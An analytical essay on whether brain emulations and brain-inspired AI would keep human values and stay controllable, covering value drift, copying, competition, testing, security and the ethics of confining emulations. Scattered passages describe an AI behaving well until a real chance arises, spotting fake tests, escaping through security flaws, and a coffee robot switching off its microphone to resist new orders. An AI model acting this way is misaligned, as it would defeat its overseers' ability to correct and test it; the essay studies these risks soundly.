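Talking to an emulation would not be enough to show that it had kept human values. In one well-known case, surgeons removed a brain tumour from a successful accountant, along with part of his frontal lobes. He still did very well on intelligence tests, but he lost his savings in a foolish business venture and two marriages failed. When Saver and Damasio (1991) asked him to reason about moral and social problems, he did at least as well as healthy people. An emulation with the same kind of fault could, like him, say what a decent and sensible person would do and still not live that way.

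Better evidence would come from what the emulation does over a long period when it has something to gain by behaving badly. Researchers would also need to know how much the original person's choices varied from year to year, because her emulation should be allowed to differ from her by about as much. They would have to collect her choices before the scan, which destroys the brain. To learn whether values survive a year of experience, they would have to run the emulation through a year of it.

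Researchers could also run several copies with different versions of P, all of which fit the laboratory data. If the copies still made the same moral choices after a simulated year, the remaining uncertainty about plasticity would matter less. If one became generous and another cruel, researchers would know that they could not tell from their data which one matched the real person. This test has the advantage of not needing the original person. But some copies might go mad or suffer, so the test would be hard to justify if emulations can feel.

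A sensible first test of whether emulation preserves values would use animals. Prairie voles form lasting bonds with a mate, which biologists measure by letting a vole choose between its partner and a stranger. If an emulated vole still preferred its partner after weeks of simulated life, and could also form a new bond as real voles do, that would be good evidence that the emulation had kept one simple kind of attachment. Nobody is close to being able to run this test, and it would be only a first step, because a person's loyalties depend on ideas as well as attachments.

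### A life that no human has lived

Even a perfect copy could turn out differently from its original, because people change with their circumstances. Mineault and colleagues point to identical twins, who start with the same genes and can lead very different lives.

An emulation would lack a body unless somebody gave it a virtual one. In the 1950s, Bexton, Heron and Scott, at McGill University, paid students to lie in a small room wearing frosted goggles and cuffs that dulled their sense of touch. The students rarely lasted more than two or three days, and many hallucinated. In follow-up work, a recorded talk about ghosts and telepathy changed the opinions of isolated students more than those of students who had not been isolated. A good virtual body and some company would probably prevent most of these effects. Hanson expects emulations to live in beautiful virtual worlds where nobody is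 ever cold or ill. But an emulation's world would depend on what someone was willing to pay for, and a copy run cheaply or illegally might have a much worse one.

Speed could isolate an emulation even in a comfortable world. Suppose a company runs the emulated nurse at 1,000 times human speed, so that she lives about 83 years in one calendar month. She waits nearly three hours if her supervisor takes ten seconds to answer a question, and about five and a half years if he goes home for the weekend. She spends most of those 83 years without the friends and family who helped make her who she was, unless they are emulations too.

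The company had good reasons to trust the nurse it scanned, but those reasons are now 83 years old from her point of view. Harris and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, followed up 174 Scottish people whose teachers had rated them at school on qualities such as conscientiousness and perseverance. The ratings at 77 had no significant relation to those at 14. This result somewhat exaggerates how much character changes, because different people did the rating at each age and teenagers change more than adults do. Still, it is one of the few studies to cover a comparable period, and it is not reassuring. Hanson thinks old minds eventually become less flexible and emulations would have to retire, perhaps after a few centuries of experience, but nobody has any evidence about human character at that age.

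Early emulations would probably be much slower than this. A detailed brain model might update its neurons 10,000 times for each second of brain time. At 1,000 times human speed, its processors would have a tenth of a microsecond to finish each update and exchange the results. Light travels only about 30 metres in that time, and the machines might fill a large building, so signals might not cross it fast enough. At five times human speed, the nurse's month would last five months, which is no stranger than a long posting abroad. The keepers of an emulation can avoid the worst of this problem by running it slowly, but they would give up much of the reason for making one.

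Copying multiplies the chances for something to go wrong. If each copy of the nurse has a one in a thousand chance of turning against people, and the copies change independently, the chance that at least one of a thousand does so is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%

The copies would share the same past and weaknesses, so they would not really be independent. If they all face the same temptation, they may all resist it or all give in. People can usually count on a traitor's colleagues to stop him, but colleagues who are copies of him would be much less reliable.

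An emulation might also edit itself. Moravec expected uploads to edit their capacity for boredom first. A person who cares about others has a reason to refuse any edit that would make her stop caring, so she would probably reject such edits if she could foresee their effects. But the effects of changing one part of a brain are hard to predict, and each change would alter the person who decides on the next one. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop at which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, worried that if emulations could gain some advantage by giving up part of their humanity, the most capable ones might no longer be quite human.

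### Are humans safe enough to copy?

People lie, fight wars and abuse power, and a faithful copy would inherit whatever makes them do so. In *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, Tim Tyler objects that human minds are not "particularly friendly or safe to be around", because they get angry and aggressive too easily and sometimes have psychotic breaks. He also thinks people would treat emulations as second-class citizens, and doubts anyone would buy a toilet-cleaning robot that wants to emigrate to Australia and become a television star. An emulation might well rebel against such a life because it had kept normal human values, so keeping those values would not guarantee that it was safe.

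Mineault and colleagues discuss the same problem under the title "Are Humans Safe?". They list warfare, favouritism towards one's own group, and mental shortcuts that leave people open to manipulation, and accept that a naive copy of the brain would reproduce these flaws. They prefer to copy only selected features, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate. This may not be safe either, since an AI with only some human drives might lack the ones that restrain the others.

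One reply, made in the transhumanist mailing-list thread *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, is that human motivation is messy and unreliable "but also a fairly known factor". The writer contrasts this with software that pursues a single top goal, which could easily turn out hostile to people by accident. They also expect a civilisation that grew out of emulations to carry human concerns into the future by default.

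This reply is partly persuasive. People know a great deal about jealousy, ambition and revenge, and have courts, elections and double signatures on cheques to deal with them. But these institutions work on people who think at about the same speed as everyone else, can't copy themselves and eventually die, and an emulated person might not have those limits. The comparison with a machine that has one goal is also less apt than it was. Today's language models learn a good deal about human morality from human writing, so the alternative to emulation is no longer obviously a mind with nothing human in it. It is hard to say whether these models are more trustworthy than an emulated person.

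Another reply is that engineers can choose to copy someone unusually good. Armies and space agencies already screen people for dangerous jobs, and careful selection surely helps. Mineault and colleagues doubt that even copying Gandhi would settle the matter, because it raises philosophical questions about identity and values. In practice, the candidates would all be people who agreed to have their brains sliced up, and the people choosing among them might value obedience or productivity more than kindness. There is also no record of how the candidates behave when they can copy themselves and outthink everyone else. Wiley reports that Randal Koene, founder of the Carboncopies Foundation, asked at the same workshop what would happen if a lone bad actor uploaded himself and came to dominate the world.

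A good person could also do terrible harm by mistake, especially if she were far more capable than everyone else and had the equivalent of thousands of years to make one. Her greater intelligence might help her avoid mistakes, but it would also let her attempt bigger things. Emulating several people with different values, so that no one person is in charge, seems wiser than looking for one exceptionally good person.

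### What competition could do to human traits

Even if no individual emulation changes, a population of them can lose human traits when some are copied more than others, as in Hanson's example of the contract lawyers.

For example, suppose that one emulation in a thousand has no interest in leisure, and that this kind grows 10% more each month than the rest because it works more and spends its earnings on copies. Its numbers relative to the others after n months are

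R(n) = R(0) × 1.1^n

After about six years it makes up half of the population, even though nobody has been persuaded to give up leisure and every copy is exact.

Bostrom describes an extreme version of this in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Humour, art, games and friendship take time and effort, and he suggests that some of them may have spread among our ancestors because they advertised a person's health and ability. Minds that can prove their quality with less effort might not need them. Uploads might also replace parts of their own minds with standard modules that worked better, until nothing conscious was left. The result, which Bostrom compares to a Disneyland without children, could be a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody in it whose life was worth anything to them.

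This is possible, but Bostrom doesn't claim to show that it is likely. We don't know whether a mind can do creative work without playfulness, or plan well without feelings. If such traits make an emulation better at its work, competition would preserve them.

It is similarly uncertain whether emulations would be happy. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether a typical emulation would suffer from constant work or enjoy it. He warns readers not to answer by imagining how they would feel if they never saw their families again. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to the book, he considers that employers would probably select people who like work, and that emulations would be free of some present causes of misery, such as injury. But it isn't obvious that happiness makes people work harder, and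 if it doesn't, competition gives no reason to expect emulations to stay happy.

### Groups of identical copies

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members are willing to die for the group's aims. He calls these groups superorganisms. His argument starts with how useful it would be to delete workers freely:

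- An owner could save an emulation at her most alert, copy her for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. This might multiply her output several times for jobs that take less than an hour.
- Trainers could teach millions of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the others.
- A group could test a saved copy's loyalty thoroughly, then replace each working copy with a fresh one before its values had time to change.

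Ordinary people would try to escape from such an arrangement, but members of a superorganism would accept it. Shulman thinks some people already have views that would allow them to accept it. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of the philosophers asked accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Others might die for their copies as soldiers die for their country. Once competition had driven wages down to the cost of running an emulation, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms undercut everyone else, who could then no longer earn enough to survive.

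Governments could forbid all this, but they might lose to governments that didn't. Shulman imagines two powers, each of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. That loss would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but for a superorganism it would be no worse than the routine deletion of copies each day, because it could replace its dead with new copies as soon as it had the hardware.

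Shulman argues that if a group of emulations keeps returning to the same saved copy, its values don't drift as Hanson feared, so the initial choice of copy could protect human values for a very long time or do lasting harm. He points out that a government could staff its army and police with copies that share one ideology and are as numerous as its other residents. It could use them to enforce a liberal constitution and ban dangerous weapons, or to run a totalitarian state that never ends. Shulman therefore thinks these groups, which he calls superorganisms, increase the danger that one power with bad values takes control of the world, but reduce the danger that unrestrained competition erodes human values. He recommends choosing, testing and raising the earliest emulations carefully.

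A difficulty with this advice is that the people best suited to found a superorganism would calmly accept being deleted millions of times, and might accept losing 90% of their side in a war. Their values would be human in that some humans have them, but they are not the values that make most people feel safe around their neighbours.

Hanson is not convinced that superorganisms would take over. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he observes that the parts of an animal or a small team share values much more closely than those of a species or nation, and infers that sharing values gets harder as groups grow. Copies that adapt to different jobs can't easily merge what they have learned, so a group that keeps returning to one saved mind would innovate less. Evolution has also long favored loyalty to teams, and pushing loyalty further might make people think less flexibly.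 Property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the same gains. For example, an emulation could agree before it was copied that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

Hanson's evidence from history is weaker than it looks, because it comes from animals and nations, which have never been able to restore their members from a saved state. That ability makes it easy to keep Shulman's groups loyal. Hanson's point about innovation is stronger, but it applies mainly to long jobs, because deleting a worker after an hour-long task loses little.

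### Hanson's more hopeful picture

Hanson's forecast in *The Age of Em* (2016) is closer to Shulman's than this disagreement suggests. He expects competition to leave a population consisting mostly of copies of about a thousand people, chosen for their extreme ability and love of work. At any one time, most emulations would be short-lived copies that split off to do a few hours' work and then end or retire to a very slow speed. As in his 1994 article, he expects that they would not think of this as dying.

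But Hanson thinks these emulations would still recognisably be people. They would have friends and lovers, feel pride and fear, and mostly stay near the range of human psychology. Each group of copies would be legally responsible for what its members did, which would give it a strong reason to keep them honest. Most emulations would be glad to exist. He expects their values to move towards those of traditional farmers, with more religion and more respect for hard work, because they would be poor and poverty tends to push people that way. Modern readers may dislike this, but Hanson replies that their own ancestors would have disliked modern people. Biological humans would mostly live in comfortable retirement on their investments. He thinks emulations would have little reason to rob them, because both would rely on the same laws to protect their property.

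The economist Bryan Caplan objects on Econlib (2016) that Hanson reasons from how humans usually behave, even though Hanson says only a tiny, hand-picked group of humans will be copied. Caplan asks why employers wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people. In a later post, Caplan (2016) predicts that a large majority of emulations would be "effectively slaves with little human personality", partly because most people, and therefore the law, would not regard them as human.

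This is also a problem for the reply that human failings are familiar. The more narrowly employers select the people they copy, the less we can predict about the copies from our experience with ordinary people. Caplan may be too confident that dull and obedient workers would be the most profitable, since many valuable jobs need initiative. But he and Hanson agree that the market would determine whose values survive, and neither thinks it would favor kindness.

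Bayesian Investor (2017) is less worried about Bostrom's empty Disneyland, placing it in the distant future, in a world where no single power is strong enough to prevent it. The post complains that people sometimes use this fear as an excuse to oppose emulation. Competition would also erode human traits in de novo AI, which has fewer to lose, and, more slowly, in biological humans. So the danger is mainly a reason to limit how much emulations copy themselves. It is much less clear whether anyone could enforce such a limit against owners who would profit from breaking it.

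## Would emulations be easier to test and control?

Emulations would be much easier to test than biological people, because their operators could save them, copy them and repeat an experiment exactly. But operators can do the same with any AI program, so emulations would be easier to control than other AI only if being a copy of a brain gave them some further advantage. The best candidate is their similarity to us, which might make them more predictable but also makes confining them much harder to justify.

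### What keepers could do

Suppose a company wants to know whether its emulated nurse would take a bribe to hand over a patient's records. A biological nurse would remember the first staged offer and might guess that the next one was also a test. With the emulated nurse, the company can save her complete state, offer her a hundred dollars, then restore the saved state and offer her a thousand. She has the same mood and memories both times, so if her answers differ, the amount must be the reason.

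They can also run two copies side by side and let only one sleep, to see whether tiredness makes her careless. They can slow her down until her supervisors can follow what she is doing, and cut her off from the internet.

Restoring her a thousand times and making the same offer would only produce the same answer a thousand times, so the keepers need to vary the situation. If she would give in to a fraction p of temptations, the chance that she resists n of them in a row is

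(1 − p)^n

For 10,000 temptations, this chance falls below 5% once p is more than about 0.0003. So if she resists them all, her keepers can be fairly confident that she would give in to fewer than three in 10,000. That would be excellent for one nurse, but if her copies together face ten million temptations a year, they could still fail up to about 3,000 times.

The calculation also assumes that the real temptations resemble the tests. Nobody can give her a real chance to seize power as a test, and if she recognises a fake one, she may behave well until a real one comes along. According to Wiley, Sandberg told the 2019 workshop that the worst AI would work reasonably well up to a turning point and then become dangerous when it was too late to do anything. He wanted people to run into the dangers earlier, while the AI was still manageable. Running a few emulations slowly at first would help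 people do that.

Test results also go out of date. The nurse learns as she works, so after a month she is slightly different from the person her keepers tested. They could restore the tested copy every evening, as Shulman's superorganisms would, but she would then lose whatever she had learned that day, including her patients' names.

### Which advantages come from the brain?

None of these methods requires an emulated brain, and most are easier to use on a language model. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so the model a company tested last month is the same one its customers use today. To repeat a conversation from a certain point, engineers mainly need the text up to that point, whereas the people running an emulation would have to save the state of an entire brain each time.

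Keepers would have an advantage in choosing tests because they are familiar with people. They know that people give in to money, flattery, the desire for revenge and threats to their children, so they could test for these first. Mineault and colleagues list "mutual understanding" among Bostrom's reasons for thinking emulation is a safer path to general AI. We could reason about emulations much as we reason about each other, and they could reason about us.

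An emulation's understanding of people may make it harder to test and control. An emulated person would know what makes people feel sorry for her, and could probably guess what a safety test looks like. The same may be true of language models, so this is not a reason to prefer them. Emulations are probably slightly easier to test and control, as long as they are faithful copies and run at roughly human speed.

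Bostrom also argues that an emulation couldn't quickly grow beyond the size of a human brain, and that it might need more hardware than other AI. This would make it easier to limit the number of emulations, at least while hardware was scarce. But he warns that once emulations started improving themselves, their behaviour might be harder to predict than that of well-designed AI built from scratch.

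*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) reports that many scientists think people could understand and limit an emulation's power. It recommends that the first people uploaded be of a suitable age and have no brain injuries or mental disorders. It also suggests uploading several AI safety researchers at the same time, in case one goes rogue. This seems more promising than relying on human guards, because the uploaded researchers could watch each other at their own speed.

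Shulman extends the idea of emulated guards by imagining two countries that distrust each other but want to enforce a treaty against dangerous technology. Each supplies copies of an emulation it trusts, and the copies work together in inspection teams. Every inspector can raise the alarm independently. The inspectors' messages are public, and are kept short so that nobody can hide a code in them. The countries regularly restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state so that they forget any military secrets they have seen.

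This would improve on present-day inspections, because biological inspectors can't forget on request. A language model could forget just as easily, but each country would have to trust it as much as it trusts its own emulated citizens. Both countries would also have to trust the computers. Shulman proposes running the inspectors inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, which works only if nobody can break into the program.

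### Theft, war and computer security

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the danger depends heavily on whether computer security favours attackers or defenders. Emulations need processor time ("CPU cycles") to run. If owners can protect this time as they protect other property, emulations have to buy or rent it, and emulation is comparatively safe. If processor time is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between countries.

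Someone who broke into a data centre running emulated people could erase them without damaging the machines, then use the machines to run copies of himself. This would make murder easier and more profitable than it is with biological people. If each copy captured two more machines a week, he would have nearly 60,000 copies after ten weeks.

One of the paper's scenarios, mentioned in the science-fiction forum thread *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, is called "The Attacker Always Wins". If attackers always won, even peaceful emulations would have a reason to strike first, because waiting could mean losing everything. Eckersley and Sandberg fear that emulations might distrust each other and mistake defensive preparations for plans to attack. Human leaders might be too slow to calm the situation.

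Biological people might start the violence themselves, especially if emulations pushed down their wages. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* discusses Hanson's prediction that emulations would live in a few giant cities, and points out that a few big bombs could kill them all. Biological people would therefore have a crude way to shut emulations down, but emulations would have good reason to fear them.

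Eckersley and Sandberg, like Hanson, think emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, while processors are slower. They are less sure about another suggestion, to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Many scans would then be ready when researchers filled in the last gaps in their knowledge, so more emulations would exist at the start and the first one would have less chance to dominate the rest.

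Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on openness also depends on security. If people can secure the computers that run emulations, publishing the technology should make it safer, because more groups could use it, making a monopoly harder to gain, and outsiders could check the software for hidden controls. If computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, publishing may be more dangerous, because thieves could then run stolen minds on stolen machines. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively expect that computers can be secured, so they recommend open research and free software. Open research needn't include publishing anyone's scan, which would let strangers run copies of that person.

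Their optimism looks more doubtful now than it did in 2014, because AI programs can now find and exploit software flaws with little human help. Defenders can use the same programs to find the flaws first, so it isn't clear who will benefit more in the long run, but an attacker may need only one serious flaw that the defenders haven't fixed. AI companies already face a version of the theft problem, because anyone who steals the file containing a model's weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

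A commenter in the forum thread expects de novo AI to arrive before emulation, and thinks highly capable AI could probably hack or enslave an upload easily. If so, the first emulations would need much better protection than Eckersley and Sandberg had reason to expect. Poor security would also weaken the claim that emulations would be easier to control, because an emulation might escape through the same flaw that lets a thief break in.

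### Is it wrong to test a person like this?

People who hope to be uploaded worry about who would control them. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), which surveys people who work on preserving patients for possible revival, mentions the danger of running on an operating system controlled by someone who may not act in your best interests. It adds that this may be more worrying if you believe the emulation would be you.

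*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* gives a simple reason to take such worries seriously. If one being deserves less moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. There could be AIs that don't differ from humans in any relevant way. So those AIs would deserve about as much moral consideration as humans.

A faithful emulation of a nurse has the nurse's memories, loves the same children and hates being lied to. Nobody has shown that only biological brains have feelings, though the biological theory of consciousness implies it.

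This creates a conflict between the values claim and the control claim:

1. We have reason to trust the emulated nurse to the extent that she has human feelings and motives.
2. To the extent that she has human feelings and motives, it is wrong to imprison, deceive or delete her.
3. So the more reason we have to trust her, the less right we have to control her.

The second premise is the argument's weak point. An emulation might have human motives without conscious feelings, in which case her keepers could trust her and control her without hurting anyone. But she would insist that she was conscious, and they would have no reliable way to tell whether she was. Confining innocent people is also sometimes right, as in a quarantine, and someone who can copy herself thousands of times may pose a danger that no biological person does. So the argument makes control harder to justify, but doesn't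 rule it out entirely.

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) recommends assuming that an emulation could have any mental property that the original has, and treating it accordingly. Researchers would then have to treat an emulated mouse as carefully as a living one, perhaps even giving it virtual anaesthesia. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg recalls switching off his computer one evening and wondering whether he had killed the neural network he was running. He decided that it was simpler than the bacteria he was squashing underfoot, but that a complex enough network might be worth caring about.

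The story of Emma, the emulation that OpenMind secretly tests, comes from Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*. They use it to argue that it would be very hard to make an emulation safe without mistreating her. When Emma makes a bad choice in a test, OpenMind erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. It makes her anxious or afraid whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs, and seven of them are closely tied to safety measures:

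| What OpenMind does | How it might help with safety | The wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes unsatisfactory copies | Gets rid of minds with dangerous goals | Destruction |
| Stages betrayals and bereavements | Tests whether her values survive distress | Inflicting suffering |
| Makes her think she has escaped | Reveals what she would do if she were free | Deception |
| Erases and replaces her beliefs | Stops her from turning against people | Brainwashing |
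| Monitors her thoughts | Detects plots | Surveillance |
| Keeps her in a sealed virtual world | Prevents escape | Confinement |
| Limits her abilities | Keeps her from becoming too powerful | Stunting |

The other three wrongs are creating her for these purposes, making her work without fair pay, and giving her no say in the laws she lives under.

OpenMind could try to make up for all this by giving Emma a lot of pleasure. Bradley and Saad doubt that it would, since most people prefer cheap meat to meat from well-treated animals. They also quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's point that supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose. And giving pleasure to later copies of Emma doesn't benefit the copies that OpenMind has already deleted.

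OpenMind could also say that a less ethical company will build emulations if it doesn't. Bradley and Saad reply that if every company reasons like this, they create the race they all fear. OpenMind also can't plead self-defence when it deletes Emma, because it created the danger by making her. This is a good reply to OpenMind, but it would be weaker against a government dealing with a dangerous emulation that someone else had made.

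Bradley and Saad think that testing Emma requires a justification even if we aren't certain she has feelings. They think it would be unreasonable to put the chance that her interests matter as much as a human's below 1%, and that even 1% is enough to require one. In the last stage of testing, her copies live through about ten billion years in total. A 1% chance that these years matter as much as human years is equivalent, in expectation, to putting people through a hundred million years of such tests.

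Emma is an unusually hard case, however, because OpenMind made her by averaging thousands of brains rather than copying one person's. She starts out incoherent, so the company has to build her character by trial and error. A faithful copy of the nurse would already have a character, and if her keepers had chosen well, they would have much less reason to brainwash her.

The nurse could also consent before the scan. Bradley and Saad argue that Emma can't properly agree to her treatment, because much of it happens before she can agree to anything, and because she can't give informed consent to tests that depend on deceiving her. The nurse could agree in advance to occasional deception, as patients in placebo trials do, and her emulation would remember agreeing.

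But volunteers in medical research can change their minds. If the emulated nurse asks to stop after 4,000 tests and her keepers let her go, they give up control over someone they haven't finished testing. If they instead restore her to a moment before she objected, they will always have a willing volunteer, but her consent will mean very little. Hanson expects emulations to accept being ended, but the reviewer in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* thinks ending them could be a huge source of conflict, since each copy would be a full person with her own identity.

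Her keepers could archive unwanted copies instead of deleting them. Bradley and Saad object that this means creating more people, and that someone would have to make sure nobody ever destroyed the archive. Archiving still seems better than deletion if somebody can be trusted to look after the copies.

*Sims and Vulnerability* argues that protecting emulations depends more on designing good institutions than on individual ethics, and that several competing institutions would protect them better than a single central one. An emulation could then, for example, leave a cruel host for a kinder one. But keepers who let her leave can't also confine her, and more hosts would give a thief more places to run a stolen copy.

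### Could emulations help control other AI?

Some supporters of emulation avoid much of this conflict by treating emulations as free people who could help keep de novo AI under control. They argue that these "digital people" would be more capable than biological people but just as trustworthy. They then give four reasons to expect less danger from de novo AI in a world with many digital people:

- AI developers could afford to have people check much more of what their systems do.
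- The gap in power between people and AI would be smaller.
- AI would be less useful, because digital people could do many of the same jobs, so companies would invest less in it.
- Society would already have learned to police large computers.

The argument about checking is the most convincing. If an AI system makes a million decisions a day and each takes a minute to check, a company would need over 2,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Three emulations running at 1,000 times human speed could do it working the same shifts. At a more realistic five times human speed, the company would need more than 400. But speed only helps with problems that a person could solve with more time. Developers can also use one AI system to check another, which would probably be much cheaper. So emulated supervisors would be worth the cost mainly if they were more trustworthy than AI supervisors, which depends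 on the values claim.

Digital people would be far more powerful than biological people, so we would be relying on their goodwill. They would be closer to AI in power than we are, but it is unclear whether they could keep up with it. Wiley reports that Tallinn compared using emulation to keep pace with AI to helping horses compete with cars.

The argument about investment conflicts with treating digital people well. Digital people with rights can demand pay and rest and refuse dull work, so employers will want AI that can't. They may compete well with AI if they have no rights, but only because their owners can treat them as slaves. Digital people would also make the economy grow faster, so companies might spend more on AI even if they spent a smaller share of their income on it.

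Digital people would have a strong interest in computer security. Anyone who broke into the computer they lived on could kidnap them, torture them or steal their secrets, so they would probably push for close policing of every machine large enough to run a person. The same policing could make it harder for dangerous AI to spread. But the pressure for it would come mostly from people who already lived on these machines, so the first digital people would have to live on machines that were not yet safe.

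## Is AI that copies only part of the brain more dangerous?

AI that copies only part of the human brain would probably be more dangerous than a faithful emulation, because engineers could copy what makes people capable and leave out what makes them care about each other. It is harder to say whether such an AI would be more dangerous than today's language models, since nobody fully understands either kind of AI.

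### Why Bostrom ranks neuromorphic AI last

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom ranks neuromorphic AI as the least safe of the three routes to general AI. As Eth explains the argument, designers would find it harder to give values of their choice to a messy system borrowed from biology than to one they had designed themselves. An emulation might be even messier, but it would already be compassionate if the original person was, while a neuromorphic AI would not inherit that compassion.

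In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) worries that programmers could build a general AI by copying some of the brain's principles without knowing why it works. They already know that the brain is a neural network, that it learns from rewards and that it processes what it perceives in a hierarchy, and they may need only a few more principles. He would prefer them to work from mathematical first principles because that would require more understanding, as a student who works out the answers in an exam has to understand more than one who copies from a classmate. Ideally, they could prove theorems about how the AI would behave as it became more intelligent.

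Whether a copied brain has compassion depends on how accurate the copy is. *Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book, includes his point that an emulation might need to be more accurate to inherit human values than to do useful work. For example, a company might copy enough of an accountant's brain to do the accounts long before it could copy her conscience. Bostrom expects neuromorphic AI to come first, then crude emulation, which would produce "a distorted human-ish mind", and then accurate emulation.

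Eth draws the argument as a J-shaped curve. Let b be how closely an AI resembles a human brain, from 0 to 1. In symbols, its expected safety is

S(b) = C(b) + H(b)

where C is the safety that comes from designers being able to choose the AI's values, and H is the safety that comes from the human values it inherits. C falls steadily as b rises. H stays low until the copy is nearly complete and then rises steeply. Total safety therefore dips before it rises, and neuromorphic AI is near the bottom of the dip.

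This depends on H rising late. If each added piece of the brain brought enough compassion to outweigh the extra mess, AI would get safer with each piece. Eth's curve is based on judgement rather than measurements. A single scale of resemblance may also mislead, because an AI could have most of the brain's parts but lack the few that compassion depends on.

Yudkowsky seems to agree with Bostrom. In an undated online comment attributed to him, he recalls workshops after a Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, where everyone wished uploads could come first. He would accept faithful uploads, but he expects the neuroscience behind them to lead first to neuromorphic AI with "neither a human upbringing, nor high-fidelity human emotions". Someone who had talked to people at one such workshop thought their wish came mostly from fear that other AI would improve itself very suddenly, rather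 than from optimism about emulation.

### Would an artificial cortex want anything?

Jeff Hawkins, who created the PalmPilot handheld computer and later co-founded a company that studies the brain, thinks that leaving out much of the brain would make AI safe. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argues that human intelligence comes from the neocortex, a wrinkled sheet about 2.5 millimetres thick and the size of a large dinner napkin. Its circuits look much the same whether they handle vision, touch or language. In blind people, the visual cortex takes on other tasks, and people can learn to write software even though humans didn't evolve to do it. Hawkins concludes that the whole neocortex runs one general learning algorithm, which engineers could copy without the complicated "old brain" underneath.

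Many neuroscientists dislike this division. Birds and reptiles have a region closely related to the neocortex, so the neocortex isn't really new, and in humans it relies on older regions such as the thalamus for thinking. But Hawkins's safety argument depends only on the weaker claim that engineers can separate the parts that learn from the parts that supply drives.

Hawkins compares what the neocortex learns to a map, which can be used for good or harm but has no goals of its own. A machine with only an artificial neocortex would likewise not try to survive or take power unless somebody gave it that goal. Chace, in *A new theory of intelligence*, quotes Hawkins as having "no concerns about unplugging a conscious machine", since people switch off every night when they sleep. Chace finds him surprisingly complacent. In *Jeff Hawkins*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hawkins says that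 he studies only the neocortex and that other parts of the brain are much involved in emotion and social life. He therefore accepts that his machine would lack much of what makes people kind, but he thinks it would also have none of their reasons for cruelty.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now researches AI safety, thinks Hawkins is roughly right about the cortex and agrees with him that intelligence and goals are separate, but replies that somebody still has to supply the goals. Hawkins himself says nobody would want to send robots to build on Mars and then find them lying around in the sunlight. To avoid that, the robots need something that makes them prefer building.

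Byrnes calls this component the Judge. The artificial cortex proposes plans, and the Judge approves or rejects them. The Judge can't be another mind that understands the world, because that mind would need goals of its own. Byrnes therefore assumes it would be a fairly simple program. It would have to build a record of which patterns of activity in the cortex to approve, without understanding what they mean. For example, if the Judge approves of a finished Mars colony, it comes to approve of the oxygen machine the colony needs, then of a gear for the machine and a lubricant for the gear.

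This could go wrong in two ways. Programmers could give the Judge a bad rule. If an AI runs a company and its Judge approves only of a higher share price, the AI may eventually learn to hack the stock exchange. Or the AI could learn preferences that conflict with the rule. Byrnes's example is Hawkins, whose book has a section on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain.

Hawkins has a reply to fears of this kind. A dangerous machine would have to accept its first order and ignore all later ones, and it would also need to control enough of the world's resources to prevent people from stopping it. He finds both conditions improbable, and asks why anyone would design a machine to ignore orders. Byrnes answers with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot wants only to fetch coffee:

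1. The robot sees its owner coming to ask for tea instead.
2. It predicts that, once it hears the new order, it will fetch tea and the coffee will never arrive.
3. Its Judge still rates plans by whether the coffee arrives, so it rejects this outcome.
4. The robot considers switching off its microphone. The coffee would then arrive, so the Judge approves.

Nobody designed this robot to ignore orders, and a sensible designer would give it a broader goal, such as fetching coffee unless someone says otherwise. Byrnes supports this, but he says nobody knows how to install a complicated goal precisely, and a goal that is slightly off may still give the AI a reason to resist correction. Hawkins's condition about resources is more reassuring for a coffee robot, which can't do much harm, but less so for an AI that is good at breaking into computers and can copy itself onto them.

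Hawkins also expects engineers to build in safety features, citing his car, which brakes for obstacles even if he is pressing the accelerator. Byrnes would include such features too. For example, a program that stops an AI from copying its own code could prevent accidents while the AI is still learning. But, like Kurzweil, he expects a much more intelligent AI to find a way around such measures unless it wants them to work.

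### Could engineers leave the goals out?

Even an AI that only learned about the world and answered questions would need someone to design its goals. This kind of AI is the most natural one to propose in defence of Hawkins, but something outside its artificial cortex would still have to direct its curiosity and make it give up on questions it can't answer. These goals are modest, and much safer than maximising a share price.

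Byrnes was once enthusiastic about an artificial cortex that learned only by prediction, without rewards. He became less enthusiastic, partly because he came to doubt that it would be as safe as he had thought, and partly because people will want robots that act. He also came to think that it wouldn't be very capable. He thinks that people think a thought partly because they expect it to be more rewarding than the alternatives, and that this is how they learn to break a problem down, brainstorm and abandon dead ends. A system without rewards might produce immediate answers but do badly on problems that take sustained work.

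The history of language models partly supports both sides. Systems that had learned only to predict text were far more capable than most people expected, and they had no obvious drive to survive. But AI companies then got much better results on long problems in mathematics and programming by using reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. Companies have a strong commercial reason to put rewards back in, so the safety of an AI without them is unlikely to protect people for long.

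### A learner and its teacher

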